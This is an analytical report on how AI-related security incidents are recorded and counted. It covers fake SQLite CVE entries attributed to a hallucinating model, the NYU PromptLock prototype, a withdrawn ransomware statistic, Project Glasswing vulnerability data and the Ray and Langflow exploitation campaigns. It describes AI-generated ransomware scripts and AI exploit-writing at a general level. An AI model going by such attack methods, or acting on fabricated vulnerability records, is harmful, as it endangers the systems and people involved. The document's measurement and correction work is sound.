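According to the entry CVE-2026-51302, SQLite kept using memory after releasing it, so an outsider could run code by sending a malicious database command. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), a file from the Dutch government's cyber security centre, includes a log of how the entry grew. The table combines this log with other sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
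|---|---|
| 27 July | MITRE publishes the record, and NCSC-NL and Red Hat import it |
| 28 July | NCSC-NL's system adds the first severity scores |
| 29 July, after midnight | The system links the flaw to 21 Red Hat products and components |
| 29 July, morning | NCSC-NL issues an advisory with a score of 10.0 |
| 29 July, afternoon | Hipp warns that the entry is fake |
| 30 July | JFrog publishes its tests |
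| 31 July | MITRE rejects the record |
| 3 August | NCSC-NL withdraws its advisory |

The maximum score came from Red Hat, whose version of Linux includes SQLite. CVSS scores come from a formula applied to a set of answers about a flaw, and the formula doesn't account for whether the flaw exists. Here the answers were that an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over a network, without an account or any action by the victim, and cause a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Those answers give about 3.9 points for ease of attack and 5.9 for impact, or 9.8 in total, the entry's score in the NVD. Red Hat also judged that the damage could spread beyond SQLite, which raised the result to the cap of 10.

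By 30 July, Red Hat had lowered its score to 7.6, which is still "high". Berger reports that the NVD rated the entries critical and that CISA agreed. These two ratings may not be independent. The NVD also displays scores from other organisations, and its *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) showed no assessment by NVD staff on the first day.

The original advisory from the Dutch centre NCSC-NL, *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in SQLite door SQLite Consortium* (2026), cited Red Hat's page and stated that SQLite had released updates to fix the flaw. Its log listed Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI among the affected products, so anyone counting AI vulnerabilities by product name could have included an invented flaw in a database engine.

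MITRE published at least two more of the fake entries on 30 July, the day after Hipp's warning. One of them, described in Wiz's *CVE-2026-51291*, gave dates for a private report to SQLite (28 April) and a fix (2 May). This timeline was more complete than those of the real flaws that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy studied, none of which had a public date for the private report.

### Which copies received the correction

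Coopersmith reported that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July. If that included the one real bug, that bug no longer has a valid record from this batch. MITRE's reason, preserved in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026), was that "further investigation showed that it was not a security issue". MITRE could give the same reason for an honest mistake, so nobody can count AI-invented flaws from these reasons. Its reason for rejecting a duplicate is more informative, and in Enginsight's *CVE-2025-52099* it names the record to use instead.

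Two other databases corrected their entries only in part. NCSC-NL (2026) crossed out the text of its advisory and added that a language model had very probably hallucinated the flaw, but the part of the file meant for software still has the 10.0 score and lists SQLite as "known affected". Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51304*, about another of the fake flaws, includes a statement that the flaw is fictitious, but the original description of the danger remains above it.

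SUSE, another Linux supplier, had told Hipp that it checked many of the entries with Claude, which judged them fabricated. In CIRCL's copy of SUSE's data, last updated on 1 August, one of them was still rated "important". On about 6 August, exploitDog's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) showed MITRE's rejection beside uncorrected descriptions from Ubuntu, GitHub and a Russian government database. exploitDog collects entries from other databases, so some of those descriptions may already have been corrected at the source.

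These leftovers matter more when software acts on them. Berger warns that an AI agent assigned to fix the flaw could search for the missing function and write a patch for code that does not exist. In *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, Constantin (2026) also considers such agents the most likely to be fooled.

SC Media's article on the correction, *Bogus SQLite vulnerabilities highlight flaws in CVE pipeline*, wrongly reported that the 49 entries outside JFrog's six concerned libraw and ESP32-audioI2S. Those 49 included more SQLite entries, such as the one Fedora had dismissed.

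### PromptLock, a university experiment mistaken for malware

On 26 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a Google service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. According to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*, the program contained prompts for an OpenAI model that anyone can download, which wrote small scripts for it during an attack. Because the prompts were in the code, investigators did not have to infer AI use from the code's style.

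They were wrong about where the ransomware came from. Md Raz and colleagues at New York University had built it to show that a language model could run a ransomware attack, and called it "Ransomware 3.0". Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NYU team uploaded a sample to VirusTotal during testing and that ESET found it without knowing its origin. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program does not work outside a laboratory.

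ESET's press release (2025) called PromptLock "the first AI-powered ransomware" in its title but described it as a proof of concept further down. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national response team on 28 August, repeated both the claim and the caveat. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* later described ESET's claim as a discovery "in the wild", which usually means criminals are using the software.

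ESET added a correction to its announcement on 3 September, after the researchers contacted it. NYU Tandon's summary, *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, states that ESET discovered the mistake only two days after the announcement. ESET still calls the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible if "ransomware" means a kind of program, but a count of attacks should not include PromptLock, because nobody is known to have used it in an attack.

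The researchers also contacted journalists, including those at iTnews who wrote *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. Infosecurity Magazine added an update to its original story, so anyone who opens the old link can find the correction. SecurityWeek published a new article, where it also pointed out that criminals were already using AI in real extortion attacks.

*NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's press-based monitor, reflects the correction and records that the prototype caused no actual harm. But the monitor could have treated ESET's announcement from a week earlier as a separate event, because it has a four-day limit on adding articles.

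### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023–2024. Two of the four researchers worked at MIT Sloan, a business school, and two at the security company Safe Security. They labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups as AI-driven. Their working paper, dated 10 April 2025, does not describe any check of whether AI was used in each attack.

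| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Labelled as using AI | Source cited beside the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | CISA advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | – |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | A website's prediction of AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | – |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 155 | Yes | CISA advisory |
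| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security company's account of an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Security company's page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Research on a group allegedly powered by AI |
| All ten | 2,811 | 2,272 attacks | |

The published figure of 80.83% is 2,272 divided by 2,811. Siegel and colleagues presented 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware attacks, but their later table gives the same number for these ten groups alone in 2024. The figure therefore seems to be the eight groups' share of attacks by the ten groups, not of all recorded attacks. The later table also describes all ten groups as "AI-associated", which would make the share 100%.

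The labels have little support. Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the cited CISA advisories mention AI. The four groups with those citations account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or 75%. If only FunkSec kept its label, the share would fall from 81% to 2.6%, and even that assumes FunkSec used AI in every attack.

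The paper has other errors. One paragraph gives totals for ALPHV and BlackBasta that are swapped in the table below it, and the paper dates the same attacks to 2024 in one place and to 2023–2024 in another. It also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks of self-spreading malware, as AI-powered attacks.

MIT Sloan promoted the figure in a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist (2025) linked to the paper and also treated it as established that criminals were rapidly adopting AI.

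Kevin Beaumont, who later criticised Anthropic's report on the Claude espionage campaign, called the MIT Sloan ransomware paper "absolutely ridiculous". In remarks quoted by Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he argued that companies investigating break-ins still mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence that AI hasn't taken over such attacks, but some could still involve it, because investigators can see how an attacker got in more easily than whether a model helped write the phishing message that stole the password.

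MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October 2025, a day after Gooding's article. Techzine reported that MIT also gave the blog post a more neutral title. Rosenquist's link pointed to the file that MIT removed. Sivesind's article still contained the claim in July 2026.

### Recording the current status of an entry

The three corrections took very different amounts of time and left different traces.

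| | SQLite entry | PromptLock | Ransomware paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recorded as | Critical flaw | First AI-powered ransomware | Evidence that AI drives 80% of attacks |
| Current status | Rejected, no such flaw | Research prototype, no known victims | Withdrawn |
| Time to correction | 4 days | 8 days | About 200 days |
| What happened to the original | Number kept, description replaced | Announcement kept, with an update | File removed, archived copy available |

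Software can handle a rejected CVE record more easily than a news update or a removed paper, because the record has a field that reads "REJECTED". Other databases still have to import the change. News updates usually explain the mistake better, but readers have to return to the article to see them. Removing a paper prevents new readers from finding it at the old address, but doesn't change the articles that cite it.

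A timeline of AI security events therefore needs a field for each entry's current status, with the date of the last change and the reason. Suppose a database publishes 100 genuine records in June, then 100 genuine records and 54 fakes in July, and rejects the fakes on 31 July. A chart drawn on 30 July would show a 54% rise. An analyst who downloads the data in August and counts every record by publication date would get the same false rise, because rejected records keep their numbers and dates. Filtering out the rejected records corrects the count. Deleting the fakes would also correct it, but then nobody could tell why the July chart showed a rise or why the Dutch government had issued a warning.

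This status field needs more values than "true" and "false". PromptLock is a real program that someone misclassified, so its entry should stay in the record, classified as a research prototype. The status must also apply to the claim rather than the document containing it. NCSC-NL's withdrawn advisory has the status "final", which means that the document is finished.

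## Project Glasswing and the rise in disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026

The CVE catalogue gained more than 86,000 records in the first ten months of 2026, so the 54 invented flaws barely affected its size. AI systems found some of the real flaws among those records. The best-known effort to find flaws with AI is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software before attackers had models as capable. The model can read a program's code, guess where it might fail, test the guess and write a working exploit with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself; the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware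 makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, received access at the launch. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before Anthropic announced the project, so any effect on public records could begin in March.

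Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Anthropic published few details because researchers customarily give a supplier 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it.

### CVE totals, forecasts and other causes of growth

Counts for 2025 differ slightly. Trend Micro (2026) gives 48,185 records, while Computer Weekly reported a final total of 49,972 from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Mosk's data contain 176,384 records published between January 2024 and late October 2026. Subtracting the roughly 40,000 from 2024 and either total for 2025 leaves roughly 86,000 to 88,000 for 2026, over 70% more than in all of 2025.

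More than half of these arrived after June. Cisco's threat research group, Talos (2026), counted close to 200 records a day through the end of that month, or about 36,000 for the half-year, so about 50,000 must have arrived in the next four months, more than 400 a day.

FIRST had expected far fewer CVEs. Its February forecast had a median of 59,427 and a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026). The catalogue passed both the February median and the June forecast with at least two months of the year left, though it was still within February's 90% range.

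It is less clear that the year started above the forecast. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that the total up to April was 46.3% above FIRST's February forecast, an excess of 6,420 records, which implies about 20,300 records in four months. But Gamblin gives the forecast for the year as 43,757, while FIRST's published median is 59,427. A third of that median is about 19,800, so by that measure the first four months were almost on target.

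Gamblin attributed the excess almost entirely to two organisations scaling up, not to software becoming less secure. A few issuers of CVE numbers (CNAs) can noticeably change the catalogue's total. According to Mosk, before Glasswing, three CNAs that specialise in WordPress plugins and small web applications accounted for a third of the records outside the Glasswing firms. VulDB, which assigns CVE numbers on behalf of researchers, issued 172 for Chinese products in April 2026 and 18 in July. SecurityBrief UK notes that clearing a backlog or changing a reporting process can also shift a year's total. Such causes, like the growing number of CNAs, raise the share of flaws that are recorded without raising the number that exist.

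### Epoch AI's counts for 21 organisations

The research institute Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by counting only high- and critical-severity flaws reported by 21 large suppliers and projects, including Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Linux and Mozilla. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the count at 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), published on 2 July, reported around 1,500 such flaws for June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

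In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) put June at around 1,550 and July at around 2,500. It said past months keep changing because CVE records receive severity scores and corrections after publication. These revisions also raised the old monthly record from roughly 440 to roughly 490, so June's multiple of the record fell from "more than 3.5" to "more than 3" even though its count rose. Some of the rise in June's count may only be rounding, because 3.5 times 440 is already 1,540.

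A single supplier can also affect the totals. In Mosk's data, Oracle's count rose from 28 flaws a month before the launch to 718 a month from June to September, more than Microsoft or Google. Oracle publishes many of its fixes in quarterly batches, so one release can make a month look unusually bad.

The rise in disclosed vulnerabilities doesn't establish whether Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks the model was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. But it thinks a surge in spending could plausibly explain the rise in flaws found, because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and OpenAI ran a similar effort called Daybreak. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found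 one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a data-transfer library that had already been heavily audited and scanned by other AI tools. Schneier (2026) goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling it simply untrue that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, but doesn't compare the models there.

### Anthropic's open-source findings

Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself, using Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and publishes a running total for each stage of the work. The May figures come from Anthropic's update, The Hacker News (2026), and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The figures for about the start of September come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the latest figures come from Anthropic (2026).

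| Stage | 22 May | About 1 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed in human review | 1,726 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | – | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| CVE numbers and GitHub advisories | 88 | 462 | 733 |

Neither the patch count nor the confirmation rate shows what share of the findings were valid, because each stage is not simply a subset of the one before. The 97 patches equal only 0.4% of the 23,019 candidates, while reviewers confirmed over 90% of the findings they checked.

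Most reports go to maintainers without review. In May, 1,129 of the 1,596 reports did, and some of those maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. At most 467 reports therefore came from the 1,726 confirmed flaws. Many other confirmed flaws had not yet been reported because Anthropic and its reviewers lacked the capacity.

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. The firms gave priority to the most serious candidates, so the rate could be quite different for the rest. The confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

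Maintainers had patched 6% of reported flaws by May and 12% by November. The number of patches depends heavily on how long ago the flaws were reported, and many of the reports were recent on both dates. Anthropic also misses some fixes that developers release without an advisory.

The last row covered only patched flaws in May, but in November it covered identifiers for all findings, patched or not. A flaw with both a CVE number and a GitHub advisory was therefore counted twice in November. Some findings also have two CVE numbers. For example, a flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, appears as both CVE-2026-40033 and CVE-2026-44421.

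Totals can also fall, as three did between October and November, including the number of reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had found many duplicates among its own findings and stopped counting them, along with some findings it had withdrawn.

The Hacker News counted the 1,726 confirmed flaws in the May figures among the 6,202 candidates that Claude had rated high or critical. Anthropic's post gives 1,587 confirmed flaws for that group, so the larger number probably covers all severities.

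Schneier found it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has partly answered this objection with a public ledger, where it posts a hash, a digital fingerprint of the full description, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. It releases the description once the disclosure period ends, so anyone can check it against the hash. A match proves that Anthropic did not change the description after posting the hash, but not that the flaw is real. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

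VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), published in July, criticised Anthropic for not updating the ledger since May. VulnCheck had kept its own list and matched 126 CVE records to Glasswing findings. When Anthropic updated the ledger in August, VulnCheck's Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in it, compared with 421 on the summary page. One of Anthropic's lists had 70 CVE numbers and another had 82. Anthropic withholds identifiers until the disclosure period ends, which would explain some gaps but not the difference between its own two lists.

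Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Headline counts of "serious" flaws could therefore fall considerably after maintainers assess the flaws. In 18 cases, developers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

### Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access

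Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, tried to separate the effect of Glasswing from everything else that happened in 2026 by comparing 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM) to 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. The study covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

The method is known as difference-in-differences. If disclosures tripled at firms with access and rose by half at firms without it, the method would credit access with a doubling. In simplified form, Mosk estimated:

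log(1 + flaws disclosed) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

The firm effect controls for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having more products than a router maker, and the month effect controls for changes common to all firms. The estimated β was 0.784, which means disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19), or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month.

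Mosk also made the comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, but only up to May 2026, because some of them may have gained access in June.

| Outcome | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| All disclosed flaws | +120% | About +40%, very uncertain |
| High-impact flaws | +150% | – |
| Flaws usable remotely without an account | +110% | – |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
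| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Number exploited within three months | – | No clear change |

Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose the most. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those of the memory errors that AI finds most easily. The increase doesn't appear to come from the release of an old backlog, which would contain many CVE numbers reserved long before publication. The median time between reserving a number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. Suppliers took no longer than before to fix flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, a large bug-buying programme.

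### Testing Mosk's main assumption

The 120% figure measures Glasswing's effect only if disclosures at the firms with access would otherwise have grown at the same rate as at the Chinese firms. Mosk found no significant divergence between the two groups in the months before access, and no effect when the test was repeated with a false launch date of April 2025. Chinese firms also published more flaws, 62 a month compared with 46, whereas they would have published fewer if China had quietly restricted disclosure in April 2026. Independent researchers kept reporting flaws in Chinese products too. These checks would not reveal flaws that the Chinese authorities kept out of every public database.

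A harder problem is that Chinese firms could not use any of the leading US models in 2026, so some of the effect attributed to Mythos Preview may come from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or from OpenAI's models. When Mosk allowed for a separate change in February, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%. Two Chinese router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, also account for a large part of the Chinese group's flaws, and their products and customers differ from Microsoft's or Apple's.

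The non-Chinese group avoids this problem, but Mosk treats all 26 of its firms as lacking access until June. One of them is Cloudflare, which Anthropic named in its May update as a partner that had already found 2,000 bugs with the model. Other firms in the group may be among the 40 unnamed organisations. If so, the 40% estimate is too low.

The source of the extra flaws also suggests that Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the rise. The firms' own teams went from about four finds per firm each month to 32, but reports from outsiders rose from 18 to 54, which added more to the total. Most of those outsiders probably didn't have the model. If unsigned entries in suppliers' advisories were also internal finds, the two increases would be about equal.

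The summary of Mosk's study states that external researchers reported about half as many flaws in Glasswing firms' code, but this covers only researchers who already had credits in 2024, and newcomers more than made up the difference. Compared with researchers who had never worked on Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on it reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code, the loss came to about one flaw per researcher every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. The established researchers were no less likely to be active in a given month, so competition from AI seems to have redirected them rather than driven them out.

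### Exploitation and what disclosures leave out

Mosk used the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues to date attacks. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers used fell, but the number they used did not clearly change. For example, if attackers use six of 400 disclosed flaws before the launch and six of 1,200 afterwards, the share drops from 1.5% to 0.5% even though the number used is the same. Mosk calls this dilution and regards the fall in the share as suggestive rather than established.

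The same caution applies to zero-days, which Mosk defines as flaws that attackers were known to be using by the day of disclosure. Their share of disclosed flaws fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms. But attackers are rarely known to be already using a flaw that a model finds by reading code, so adding many such flaws lowers the share almost automatically. If defenders were finding the same flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days should also fall, and it had not. It may be too early to tell, because attackers probably developed most of the mid-2026 zero-days before the launch.

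The study's main limitation is that it counts disclosed flaws, while security depends on how many remain. The estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. That would make a big difference if their products had 5,000 flaws left but almost none if they had 500,000, and nobody knows which figure is closer. Mosk also cannot observe whether users installed the fixes.

Disclosures also do not show how many flaws a company has found. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, but in Mosk's data it averaged about one public record a month from June to September. Cloudflare runs much of its software on its own servers and can fix it there without a CVE record. JPMorganChase, a launch partner, had no records. Mosk therefore considers the results a lower bound on what firms discovered with the model.

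### Which flaws count as AI-discovered

A flaw gets the label "AI-discovered" when someone states publicly that an AI system helped find it and someone else adds it to a list. That statement is often missing. The optional credits field names a finder in only 43% of the CVE records Mosk studied. Mosk raised the share to 73% by adding suppliers' advisories, bug bounty pages, code changes and researchers' own articles, which left 47,630 flaws without a known finder.

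Whether a flaw is recorded as an AI discovery also depends on how the credit is worded. Under Mosk's rules, the AI system is the finder if the credit goes to "Claude", but if it goes to a person "using Claude", the person is the finder and the tool is noted separately. If a supplier's employees find a flaw with a model and the advisory credits only the internal team, the record doesn't show that AI was involved. Many of the flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products could therefore be missing from lists of AI discoveries. The label can also overstate AI's role, since it doesn't distinguish a model that found a flaw on its own from one that helped a person confirm a suspicion.

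The Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative tracks AI-assisted vulnerability discoveries, and Garrity keeps a list of CVE records credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck merged the two into a list of 1,061 flaws. Attackers were known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, in products including Windows, the Linux kernel and the publishing platform Ghost. The Ghost flaw was the only one of the 126 Glasswing records with known exploitation.

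VulnCheck concluded that AI-discovered flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others, because 1.3% of them had been exploited, about the same as the 1.4% rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026. But the two rates measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed list that attackers have used so far. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly listed as exploited, including many from earlier years, divided by the number of CVE records published in the same six months. The 1.3% is also based on only 14 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. And many of the 1,061 flaws on the list were recent, so attackers had had little time to use them, and investigators little time to notice. The result is good evidence that there was no wave of attacks through these flaws by July, but weak evidence that they are only as dangerous as other flaws.

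### The CVE forum and the pilot for AI companies

At the CVE Program's forum on 30 July, speakers disagreed about how alarming the growth was. Gamblin, in a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", argued that the catalogue exists to name flaws and that a longer list of names is not a catastrophe. Speakers who have to process the reports were more concerned. Stig Palmquist, who works with maintainers of the Perl programming language's software archive, complained that long AI-written reports can make even genuine flaws harder to assess. Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies receiving outside reports of flaws they had found themselves months earlier. Each duplicate report takes time to check, even though the flaw should have only one record in the catalogue.

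Participants also disagreed about whether the reports were getting better. Many thought quality had dropped sharply, while others had seen clearer writing and better sample attacks. The CVE Program's summary suggests that polished reports that can still be wrong are replacing obvious nonsense, which would make bad reports take more work to reject. The mix of participants may have made the responses more negative, as 49% received or validated reports, and researchers were generally more positive about automation than maintainers.

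Some of the proposed remedies would have helped with the fake SQLite entries. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented a tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. Others wanted reporters to include a tested fix with their report. Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes discussed there needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them.

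The CVE Program has also designed a trial in which AI companies would assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's software. *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets a six-month evaluation period, after which the program may extend, change or end the trial. Participants must have a person validate each finding, provide reproducible evidence, check for duplicates and, where feasible, propose a fix. They may not number a flaw if the software's supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, they must first offer the supplier the choice of a CNA, and may publish a record themselves if no CNA has done so after 72 hours.

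The pilot could make some AI discoveries easier to count, because their records would name an AI company as the issuer. It would not help with flaws in products from Microsoft, Google or Apple, which issue their own CVE numbers. It could also cause a jump in the totals, because participants should give a CVE number to every qualifying flaw they disclose, whatever its severity, while maintainers now often choose a GitHub advisory instead. Of the 733 identifiers for Anthropic's findings in November, 503 were GitHub advisories. If Anthropic joined and assigned CVE numbers to all of those flaws that lacked them, the CVE catalogue could grow by up to 503 records without any new discoveries.

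## Ray, Langflow and the disagreement over how much is exploited

To count an exploited flaw, someone has to notice an attack, work out which flaw the attacker used and get a catalogue to accept the evidence. The companies that count these flaws disagree about how fast exploitation grew in 2026. People also disagreed about whether what attackers used in Ray, a program for running AI workloads, was a vulnerability.

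### The disputed flaw in Ray

Ray is free software that spreads AI and other Python programs across a cluster, a group of computers working together. Its maintainer, Anyscale, has named Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users. In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws to Anyscale, which fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray had no login, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control page over the network could run any program on the cluster.

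Anyscale argued in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the missing login was not a vulnerability "or even a bug". Its reasoning was that Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit, and anyone who can reach the control page already has permission to do that, so the missing login gives them nothing extra. In Anyscale's view, the cluster's owner has to keep outsiders off the network. The company also feared that a login would make users careless about network protection. It accepted that others might reasonably disagree and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of protection.

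AI companies make a similar argument when they reject reports on the grounds that a model behaved as designed. The argument is consistent, but it relies on users knowing what they must protect. Oligo Security, a company that monitors running software, found that an official deployment guide encouraged people to open the control page to every network connection on the machine. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the feature or the flaw.

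The CVE record has a "disputed" tag, which means the CVE Program takes no position on who is right. According to Oligo Security, many scanning tools ignored disputed records, and OSV, the database of open-source flaws, did not list this one. Security teams could therefore scan an exposed cluster and get no warning.

OSV later added the flaw, but its *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) entry, last changed in August 2026, lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. Bishop Fox's (2023) advisory covers the same two versions but adds that version 2.8.1 still had no login. A scanner that only compares version numbers with OSV's list would pass 2.8.1 as safe. Bishop Fox had also swapped the CVE numbers of this flaw and another, which it corrected on 4 December 2023, so anyone who copied the advisory before then may have recorded the wrong flaw.

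### The ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using the flaw for about seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers used victims' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. The machines contained passwords, customer databases and access keys for OpenAI, Slack and cloud accounts. Oligo called the campaign the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through a flaw in AI infrastructure.

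The size of the campaign depends on what one counts. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. In TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, Oligo's researchers cited about 500 exposed internet addresses, which could belong to hundreds of organisations. Anyscale replied that, to its knowledge, none of its customers had reported related malicious activity. This is weak evidence about the campaign, because people can run the free software without being Anyscale's customers.

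Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a second campaign by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. They reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Attackers had not broken into all of these, and some were decoys that researchers had set up. (A chart caption in the same report describes the growth as tenfold, which would put the starting figure nearer 20,000.)

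Lumelsky and Elbaz also inferred from comments in the attackers' code that a language model had written part of it. This evidence has the same weakness as the script's style in Google's unnamed zero-day case. If they are right, the attackers used AI to attack AI systems, so the campaign could appear in two separate counts.

*ShadowRay*, MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the first campaign, gives September 2023 as "first seen" and March 2024 as "last seen". Oligo published its findings in March 2024, so the end date may reflect when investigators stopped reporting rather than when the attackers stopped.

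In November 2025, VulnCheck gave the missing login a second number, CVE-2025-34351. Ray 2.52.0 had introduced an optional login, but it was off by default. VulnCheck withdrew the number within six days at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) says the record did not identify "a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with the older one. The first objection would also apply to the older record, which is still valid. The withdrawn record is now marked "rejected", like those for the invented SQLite flaws, so anyone counting fabricated flaws by that status would include a real weakness that attackers had used.

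CISA appears never to have added the ShadowRay flaw, CVE-2023-48022, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Expel names 11 AI-related flaws that CISA had added by 19 August 2026. They include a newer flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593, but not the ShadowRay flaw. CISA requires a clear remedy for each entry, and the ShadowRay flaw never received an ordinary patch, which may explain its absence.

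### The Langflow flaws missing from CISA's catalogue

Langflow is a tool for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen. In July 2026, VulnCheck reported that attackers were exploiting two of its flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. The attackers collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. Neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue at the time.

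Both were still missing from Expel's list, whose last entry is dated 19 August. CISA may have added them since. The list does include CVE-2026-0770, which CISA added on 21 July and which is easy to mistake for CVE-2026-0769.

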